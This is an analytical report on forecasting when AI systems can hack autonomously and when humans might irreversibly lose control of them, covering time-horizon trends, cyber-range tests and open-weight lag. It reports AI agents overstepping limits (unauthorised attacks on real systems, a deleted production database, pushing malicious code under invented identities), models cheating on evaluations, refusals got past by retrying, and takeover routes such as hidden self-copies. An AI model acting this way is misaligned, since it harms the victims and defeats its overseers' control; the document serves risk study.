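# Timelines for autonomous AI hacking and irreversible loss of control

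## What is being forecast, and how such forecasts are made

Two forecasts about artificial intelligence often appear together. The first is when AI systems will be able to plan and carry out a cyberattack from start to finish without human help, which researchers call autonomous offensive cyber capability. The second is when people will lose control of AI systems, meaning that the systems act against their overseers' wishes and the overseers cannot readily correct or stop them. In the worst case the loss is irreversible, and people have no realistic way to regain control. By late 2026, researchers and company heads had predicted dates for both, some only months away.

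People ask the two questions together because an AI system that can break into computers can reach the machines, accounts and monitoring tools that human control depends on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks researchers to keep watching models with the strongest hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in case they could power agents that operate on networks entirely on their own. Some events also count as evidence on both questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) discusses three sets of incidents from the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real outside systems during hacking tests.

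The evidence behind the two forecasts is very uneven. A laboratory can test a model's hacking by setting it to work on a practice network and counting the machines it breaks into. Irreversible loss of control has never happened, so researchers instead study behaviors they suspect could contribute to it, such as deception or resistance to shutdown.

### What "AI hacking" can mean

A claim that AI can now hack may refer to any of four abilities, and years may separate them.

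The most modest form of AI hacking is helping a human attacker. A person picks the target and makes the decisions, while the model drafts a phishing email or explains a piece of code. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, cite confirmation from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units had already used language models to work through stolen mailboxes and map networks. Help of this kind mainly changes who can attack. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reach that conclusion in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study that compares AI agents with people.

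A model may also complete single tasks on its own, such as finding a flaw in a program or writing the code that exploits it. Most measurements are of this ability. A model's time horizon, for example, is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how many hours they take a human expert.

Attacking a whole network unaided is harder, because the system must string many such tasks together and decide what to do next. Security specialists divide an attack into the seven stages of the "cyber kill chain", which runs from reconnaissance, through making and delivering a tailored exploit, to the attacker's final aim, such as wiping a server. In mid-2025 Dubber and Lazar found AI tools that could complete every stage except the last with little or no help. The last stage required a reliable planner to direct the other tools, and they saw the lack of one as a problem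 of integration more than of basic ability. Testers measure this kind of hacking on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks.

The most demanding ability is sustaining a campaign for weeks against defenders who notice the intruder and fight back. Spies who entered many American government networks through SolarWinds software in 2020 stayed hidden for months. Tests with live defenders are rare. Sperisen and colleagues explain that such tests cost more to build and that their results depend on how good the defenders are, but that simpler settings are now too easy for AI agents.

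An attack with many steps is much more likely to succeed if the attacker can retry the steps that fail. Suppose an attack needs ten steps, and each attempt at a step works 90% of the time. With one try per step, the attack succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). With up to three tries per step, it succeeds about 99% of the time. A practice network that never reacts allows these retries, but an alert defender who spots the first failure prevents them. A model that succeeds on such a network may therefore still be poor at a long campaign against an alert defender. It may not need to be good at one, though, since many real organisations monitor their networks poorly.

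### What counts as losing control

Definitions of loss of control differ more than definitions of hacking, and the choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Singapore Consensus reserves the term for systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". On a broad reading of the European wording, loss of control has already occurred, because in 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite explicit orders to change nothing, though nobody thinks people lost control of that agent for good. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that writers on the subject often don't define control itself, and usually have in mind a takeover by capable AI systems with the wrong goals.

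The most useful attempt to sort this out comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the damage in money. They rated each scenario by its severity (how many people it harms and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and used these ratings to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

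They call the mildest one Deviation. The system does something its users did not want, and people stop it easily and cheaply, as with the deleted database. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, the inflation-adjusted level at which American security agencies once classed a cyberattack on data as a national event. They do not consider Deviation a loss of control. In Bounded Loss of Control, the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the affected systems offline. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category. The other four are in Strict Loss of Control, which is maximally severe and permanent, and all four end in human extinction.

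Apollo had no separate measure of persistence, so it used the same dollar figure for both scales, reasoning that longer-lasting disasters cost more. Its chart therefore has no place for an outcome that is permanent but does not kill everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers such outcomes by dividing losses according to whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". It notes that the impossible cases need not end in extinction, since humanity might survive in a marginal position that it can never leave. Irreversible loss of control is therefore a wider category than Apollo's Strict degree. It includes most versions of an AI takeover, the outcome the researcher Paul Christiano forecasts, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisive choices and people cannot stop them.

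### What would make a loss irreversible

Surviving copies are one obstacle to recovery, because a shutdown works only if it reaches every copy of the system. Gruetzemacher thinks a hostile system might leave dormant clones on scattered devices, or start up again once the authorities relax their measures. But to operate at global scale, a hidden copy needs data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots, and people can cut these off, though doing so would cause disruption. Gruetzemacher accepts a system's survival as long as it cannot operate freely.

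Shutting down an AI system does more harm when people depend on it. If power grids and hospitals run on the system, people may still be able to turn it off but not dare to. The most drastic measures that Gruetzemacher considers include shutting down the electricity supply, which could threaten the life support of billions. Over a longer period, people might forget how to manage without the system or fail to agree on turning it off. Control could be lost this way without hostile intent or hacking.

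Finally, the AI might outmatch any human response. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. Most arguments for it assume superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at almost every intellectual task.

A forecast of irreversible loss of control is partly a forecast of how much people prepare, because preparation could make an otherwise permanent loss recoverable, though still ruinous. Gruetzemacher proposes, among other things, physical emergency switches for energy plants and hardware that won't run autonomous machines without a cryptographic key. Such forecasts may also be hard to score, because a predicted year could pass without agreement on whether the prediction came true. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can name the moment when control was lost.

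### From a successful hack to a loss with no way back

The route from hacking to irreversible loss has five steps, and they do not all depend on the same things.

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The system can attack networks unaided | Capability |
| It acts against its overseers | Motive, or a malfunction with the same effect |
| It gains computing power, or places copies of itself, beyond their reach | Capability, and a motive to use it |
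| It persists while people try to remove it | Capability, measured against that of the defenders |
| People cannot recover | The system's power, and society's dependence and preparation |

"Motive" here means what researchers prefer to call "propensity", which is how often, and in what circumstances, a system does the harmful things it is able to do. The word implies nothing about feelings. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in leading models, states that loss of control requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control.

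Hacking skill clearly helps with more than the first step. A system that can break into a company's network can also steal cloud accounts to run on, and has some knowledge of how defenders look for intruders. Dubber and Lazar think this makes cyberspace the most plausible setting for a loss of control. They find the usual accounts vague about how a machine with bad goals would do large-scale damage, and they propose a mechanism that doesn't require superintelligence. A state builds an autonomous cyberweapon to attack electricity, fuel and water, perhaps as an automatic means of retaliation, and deploys it before fully testing it. A malfunction then puts it outside the state's control. Unlike a rogue tank, which runs out of fuel, the software can copy itself and keep going. The hostile aim comes from the state, so the second step doesn't require the system to have a goal of its own. This is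 a good argument that a catastrophe could happen, but a weaker one that the loss of control would be permanent, because the remedies Dubber and Lazar propose, defensive AI and non-digital backups, assume that people could outlast the attack.

On the second step, the incidents of summer 2026 offer suggestive but limited evidence. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the agents seem to have been fixed on finishing their task, with no sign of any broader goal. All the incidents also shared three enabling conditions: somebody had switched off some of the safeguards, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some path to the internet. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) uses such facts to object that, in the OpenAI case, people lowered the safety limits, designed the test environment and supplied the tool that reached the internet, and that someone could have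 reviewed and prevented each of these decisions. This seems right about that incident, but it is less reassuring about the future, because forecasting loss of control also involves forecasting whether people will keep making decisions like these.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the laboratory evidence. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that would contribute to a loss of control. Three of its authors independently rated how well each study measured what it claimed to measure and how far its results would hold outside the laboratory. The review rates the evidence "weakly plausible" overall. It gives the same rating to strategic deception, which bears on the second step and has the broadest evidence. For autonomous replication, which the third step requires, it covers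 two studies with conflicting results and rates the evidence "speculative".

These labels grade the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean a low probability. The studies also cover only models available up to mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field. There may also be a limit to what such studies can ever establish, because a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape and survive on the open internet would involve letting it try.

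Along this route, the date of the first step is only the earliest possible date for the last. Suppose that in 2027 an AI system can attack well-run networks unaided. Irreversible loss might come soon afterwards if that system already had the motive and could manage the third and fourth steps with its existing skills. It might take decades, or never come, if developers train systems that lack the motive or if people keep the means of recovery. Forecasters cannot use trends in hacking scores to tell which case applies.

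### Where the dates come from

Forecasters arrive at their dates in four main ways. The most mechanical is to extend a measured trend. They plot past test scores, choose the score at which the feared event becomes possible, and find the year in which the trend line reaches it. But the scores are only a proxy, because the tests use tasks with clear answers, and a forecaster has to guess what score corresponds to the ability to carry out a month-long hacking campaign against a defended bank.

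Others write a scenario, a story of the coming years with dates attached. This forces the author to say who does what and in what order, and it often reveals gaps that a graph would hide. But scenarios tend to become vague where the stakes are highest. Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for their cost to be estimated. They note that extinction scenarios are especially unclear because so much in them is hypothetical.

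Individual judgement can draw on everything a person knows, including unpublished results from inside a company. But outsiders cannot check how that person weighed the evidence, and the people who know most often have a stake in the answer. The commentary in The National Interest argues that when AI companies warn of models slipping out of control, they stress the direction of the technology and neglect their own choice to keep developing it.

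Surveys of many people average out individual quirks and show how much experts disagree. Their weak point is that respondents may interpret the question differently. People use "loss of control" so loosely that, of two respondents who name the same year, one may be thinking of a deleted database and the other of the end of human government.

The resulting numbers can be conditional forecasts, unconditional probabilities by a date, or median dates. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that AI developers press ahead without slowing down. She puts the chance of irreversible loss of control by the end of 2030 at 40% if they press ahead and 10% if they slow down. These two figures are conditional forecasts, because each holds only if its condition is met. Her unconditional probability by the end of 2030 is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%. If her probability for later dates rises to 50% by the end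 of 2038, then 2038 is her median, the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Newspaper reports of "40% by 2030", "28% by 2030" and "2038" could therefore all describe the same opinion. A forecaster who thinks the event will probably never happen has no median date, but may still see a worrying chance of it in the next three years.

### Signs to watch for

Besides forecasting dates, researchers can track the risk by watching for warning signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that American intelligence services developed in the Cold War. Analysts listed in advance the moves that would precede an attack, then watched for them. In the paper, an indicator is a behaviour on such a list, and an indication is a documented case of it.

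Their list has seven indicators:

- scheming, the covert pursuit of wrong goals behind an appearance of obedience
- manipulation, which includes picking out and exploiting vulnerable users
- deception, the systematic creation of false beliefs in people
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding errors to escape correction
- unauthorised resource acquisition, for instance getting into networks or accounts beyond the system's permissions
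- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that worked in training and does harm in new situations
- model and behaviour drift, a gradual decay of good behaviour during use

Nearly all of these concern what a system tends to do, so they are relevant mainly to the second and third steps of the route described above. The list does not include hacking skill itself.

An accompanying scale of warning levels runs from 0 to 5. At Level 0 nobody has observed any of the indicators, and at Level 1 they appear only in research settings. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several findings that point to the same indicator, and Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 control has broken down and corrective measures no longer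 work.

In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology rated the summer's incidents Level 2, but the rating is debatable. In the most serious case, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing invented online identities to push malicious code into a public software project. The Institute for Security and Technology found three indicators together in that case, which is one of the criteria for Level 4, although the incidents were few and the British testers found no evidence of harm. The February framework does not specify whether a case must meet every criterion for a level or only some. It also does not tie the levels to times, so a Level 2 rating does not indicate when, or whether, Level 5 will be reached.

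## The measured trend in the length of hacking tasks AI can complete

Researchers have measured one of the four hacking abilities, completing a single task without help, often enough to plot it over several years. They plot the length of the tasks that the best models can complete, which for hacking has doubled every few months. Extending the trend gives a projected date for any level of skill. The reliability of these dates depends on how the testers measured each point, and by mid-2026 some of the dates could already be checked against events.

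### How the time-horizon method works

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the method in March 2025 for software engineering, and others soon applied it to hacking.

Testers choose tasks that a program can mark as solved or unsolved, then time human experts on them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR did this for its 228 tasks. Engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of any one very slow attempt. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

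Models then attempt the same tasks on their own, usually several times each. The testers score only whether a model succeeds, not how long it takes. A "two-hour horizon" therefore means that a model can often complete a task that would take a person two hours, not that it can work for two hours. The model may finish in a few minutes.

For each model the testers next fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

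log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of solving a task that takes a person t minutes. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and it falls by β each time the task doubles in length. A more able model has a higher α. The log odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the 50% horizon, the task length at which p is 50%, is 2^(α/β) minutes.

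Finally the testers plot the horizon of each leading model against its release date, leave out models that were not the best of their time, and fit an exponential:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

In this formula, t is the number of months since a starting date, H₀ is the horizon on that date, and D is the doubling time in months. With a starting horizon of 10 minutes and a doubling time of six months, the horizon is 40 minutes after one year and 160 minutes after two. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizons are calculated without using release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth. The points have fit an exponential so far, but no theory guarantees that they will continue to.

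Testers usually report the horizon at 50% or at 80% success, and the two are easy to confuse. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, its chance of success is 35% on four-hour tasks, 65% on one-hour tasks and 77% on half-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes, so its 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Comparing one group's 80% figure from last year with another group's 50% figure from this year could therefore show a fivefold increase, more than two doublings, even if the models had not improved.

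There is no standard conversion between the two thresholds either, because the ratio depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical puzzles, also fits a different curve, in which success decays exponentially with human working time. On that curve, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, compared with a fifth in the example above. Doubling times are safer to compare, because both horizons grow at the same rate if the curve keeps its slope from one model to the next and only shifts towards longer tasks.

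### The AI Security Institute's doubling times

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. It measures their time horizons with a suite of narrow, self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. In some exercises the model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, and in others it attacks a website.

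In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon on these tasks was doubling every eight months, at both the 50% and the 80% threshold. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. In April, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both performed well above either trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, left open whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

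The estimated doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 within three months, so the estimate is not very stable. Both figures are based on a small number of models, and the earlier one on even fewer. AISI did check that no single model was responsible for the February result. Whichever model it left out, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The length of software engineering tasks AI can complete is growing at a similar pace. AISI calculated from METR's data that it has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, at the 80% threshold. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) estimates that METR's 50% horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or a little over four months. This is some evidence that AISI's hacking tasks are not unusual, but the hacking and software trends are not independent, because the skills overlap and many of the same models took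 both kinds of test.

AISI acknowledges several limits of its design. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for these six.

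Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. That condition is a major limitation, because the suite's exercises test one skill at a time and have no defenders.

### Peters's precursor and the Lyptus study

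Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied the method to hacking some months before AISI announced a doubling time. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined five collections of tasks, 552 in all. The shortest were terminal commands that an expert types in about a second, and the longest was a competition puzzle that took the first successful team 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and that horizon was doubling about every five months.

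Peters paid for the work privately and called it a rough research note. Only one of the five collections included real human completion times, which were those of the first team to solve each puzzle. Peters estimated most of the other times with the help of AI. Each model got one attempt at each task, with a limit of 25 actions on the harder collections. With so few attempts, luck matters a lot. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributed to noise.

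Peters later planned a sequel with Jack Payne to address these weaknesses, with time estimates from a paid professional, several runs per task, and flaws in real software alongside the competition puzzles. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a larger study of a similar kind in spring 2026. It involved ten professional security experts and 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the study's headline doubling times of 9.8 months across leading models since 2019 and 5.7 months across those since 2024. With two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

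| Who measured | Tasks | Success threshold | Doubling time | A horizon from the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | Hacking | 50% | About 5 months | 6 minutes (best models of mid-2025) |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 months | |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Lyptus, spring 2026 | Hacking | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | 3.1 hours (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
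| Malo and colleagues, from METR's data | Software | 50% | About 4.2 months since 2023 | |

The recent doubling times agree fairly well, but the horizons do not. Going from Peters's six minutes in mid-2025 to Lyptus's three hours in early 2026 would take five doublings in about eight months, far faster than either study found. Extended back to mid-2025, the Lyptus trend implies a horizon of roughly 70 minutes for the best models, more than ten times what Peters measured.

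Much of this difference probably comes from whose completion times were used to measure task length. Peters took the longest times from elite competition teams, and using faster people makes each task count as shorter, which lowers every model's measured horizon. The runs also differed in how much work a model could do before the tester stopped it. The speed of the trend is therefore better established than the length of task that models can complete at a given time, and a forecast needs both.

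Models complete some tasks by cheating, which makes the measured horizon too long when testers miss it. Several times, Peters caught models searching the web for published solutions and cut off their network access. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

### How the token budget changes the trend

A model's horizon also depends on how many tokens it can use. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At 5.7 months per doubling, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

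AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, explains why. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the tester records a failure when the agent has only run out of tokens. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only when the budget reached ten million tokens or more.

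AISI and the security company Irregular found that extra tokens soon stopped helping many older models, because they lost track of their progress and could not recover from mistakes. Newer models recover better, and hacking suits them because an agent can run its exploit and see whether it works. On a medical benchmark, where the agent has no such check, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper by AISI researchers and others, adds that the best way to use the tokens depends on the task, for instance in one long attempt or several short ones. Two testers with equal token budgets may therefore measure different time horizons.

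A larger token budget helps newer models most, so it makes the trend steeper as well as higher. For models released over the preceding year, AISI found a slope about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A slope that much steeper would shorten the February doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, but this is only an illustration because the February figure covers a somewhat longer period. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure involves some extrapolation because it is longer than the longest task AISI had in May.

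The cap of 2.5 million tokens keeps old and new models comparable, and AISI said in May that without it success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. But results under the cap are a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because few serious attackers would stop at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the price of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost around two dollars.

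### From 16 minutes to 12 hours

A forecaster in early 2026 could have estimated when models would reach an 80% horizon of 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task, by starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. Twelve hours is 45 times as long, which requires about 5.5 doublings (log₂ 45). At 4.7 months per doubling, that takes just under 26 months from the end of September 2025, giving a date of November 2027. At eight months per doubling, it takes 44 months, giving May 2029.

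AISI's two estimates, made three months apart, give dates a year and a half apart. The faster trend ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time, which gives a window from August 2027 to January 2028.

By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Taken at face value, these results mean that models could solve the suite's longest tasks 18 months earlier than the faster trend predicted and three years earlier than the slower one predicted.

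That probably overstates the error. A horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, and the longest tasks are not always the hardest. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, an earlier version succeeded on only 73% of expert-level attempts, even with up to 50 million tokens. In July AISI put the frontier's 80% horizon at about two hours under the 2.5-million-token cap. The 4.7-month trend would have reached two hours in mid-November 2026. If the July figure describes the models of April, they reached that horizon about seven months early. AISI may have fitted its curves differently in May and July, so the comparison is rough.

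*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, got a similar answer without using human timings. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding new flaws, because companies had also begun to spend far more on looking for them.

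Extrapolation correctly predicted that the horizon would keep growing fast, but it predicted dates that were too late. Even with the faster trend, the error was about seven months on the more careful reading and 18 months on the cruder one. The range of August 2027 to January 2028 did not cover this error because it reflected how precisely the past data points determined the trend line, and the next points departed from that line. One early arrival does not prove that trend forecasts are always too late. A steeper line drawn now through two models from a single month would rely on even less data than AISI had in November.

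Equal steps on the plot may also not be equal steps in skill. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's software tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon falls inside that range. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, which nobody has shown, some of the rapid growth from that starting point required little improvement in skill. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the pattern of the present ones, and the next increase in horizon could be unusually easy or unusually hard.

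The six long tasks cannot show how long the horizon has become, because a model that could manage tasks of up to 12 hours would score the same on them as one that could manage 12-day tasks. To find the length at which success drops to 80%, testers need tasks that the model often fails. If it solves every long task, the data contain almost no failures from which to estimate that length, which is why AISI's upper error bars for the two newest models are very large.

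Six tasks is also a small sample. A model that could solve only 61% of all possible day-long tasks would still solve six out of six about one time in twenty. Repeating the attempts would add little evidence about other tasks of the same length, because a model that has solved a task once will usually solve it again. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs at the same task all had the same result 83% of the time, whereas independent runs would have agreed about 60% of the time.

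The last entry in METR's plot of software horizons was Claude Mythos, in May 2026. AISI announced harder tests with active defences, but by late October it had published no newer doubling time for hacking tasks. Its most recent finding on the pace, from July, was that the trend is steeper at larger budgets.

### When anyone can run the model

The date when the best models can complete hacking tasks of a given length is when whoever controls those models gains that ability. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to secure their own software. The developer of any closed model can also monitor its use, block harmful requests and ban users. Developers cannot do this with open-weight models, whose files are public. Anyone can download one, train it to stop refusing requests, and run it on a private machine where nobody is monitoring it, and the developer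 cannot take the copies back.

AISI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the earlier closed model with about the same results and counting the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking when AISI ran its tests, came out in June 2026. On the narrow tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of 4.3 months according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. On the cyber ranges, which require longer attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus's figure of 5.7 months is within the newer range.

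If a closed model first reaches some level of hacking skill in January 2027, an open-weight model should match it between May and August 2027. From then on, no developer's safeguards can keep that level of skill from criminals. Forecasts of widespread criminal use should therefore include this lag between closed and open-weight models. Forecasts of what a company's own system might do should not include it, and should perhaps be a few months earlier, since developers have their models before they release them. Defenders have until the open-weight model arrives to find and repair weaknesses with the help of the closed models.

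For the two models of April 2026, the same calculation gives a date between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make jumps as large as those two models did. The first evidence came from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the American government's testing centre, included a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

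UK AISI and CAISI did not convert this into months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats it as consistent with the estimated lag of four to seven months. That seems fair, but Kimi K3 came out only three months after Mythos Preview, so it could fall well short of that model without contradicting the estimate.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. If the frontier's horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind has a little over half that horizon, and one seven months behind has about a third. If the doubling time shortens, the same lag means a larger difference.

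Refusals did little to limit the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally declined a task, but AISI got past this by retrying a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. Open-weight models were also cheaper in two comparisons, each limited to tasks that both models solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, so the true lag may be a little shorter than it estimated.

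## Attacks on simulated company networks, from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI and hacking. The agencies predicted that the most advanced models would surpass industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) reported this as a warning that AI might "breach and overwhelm" the defences of governments and businesses within months.

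The word "overwhelm" is the NTD reporter's, and it makes the prediction stronger. The agencies predicted what AI would be able to do, and NTD's version adds that attackers would gain an advantage over defenders. AI could greatly change both attack and defence without leaving defenders worse off, if it helped them as much as it helped intruders. Tests on cyber ranges are good evidence of what AI can do but much weaker evidence of which side would gain the advantage, because the ranges so far have had no defenders who react.

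### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

When the agencies issued their warning, models had already completed two of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. The better known, The Last Ones, targets a small simulated corporate network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI deliberately built a vulnerable route through the network, so every model that attempted the attack had a way to succeed.

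In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. No model had done so before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its seven incomplete attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. One possible explanation for the gap between the complete and incomplete attempts is that the range has a few hard steps around the middle, and that a model which gets past them usually reaches the end.

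Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack the industrial part.

In May, a later version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The rise from three completions of The Last Ones to six is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good models with ten attempts each would differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is more convincing, because no earlier model had completed that range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which means that a second company had reached this level within weeks.

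AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. The ranges had no active defenders and little defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and planned harder ones.

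### RAND's comparison of agents with assisted novices

RAND published its comparison of AI agents with people three days after the Five Eyes warning. In an earlier study, RAND had given novices and people with technical training eight hours to solve hacking puzzles and let them consult the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots' help made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles.

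Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each puzzle in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used plain instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung.

Between the studies, the models improved, and the person no longer had to carry out the model's advice. A novice with a chatbot must understand each suggestion, type it in correctly and report what happened, and can fail at any of these steps. An agent does all of this itself. Because both changes came at once, the comparison does not show how much each contributed. It does show that, within about eight months, the earlier, reassuring result was a badly outdated measure of what novices could do with AI.

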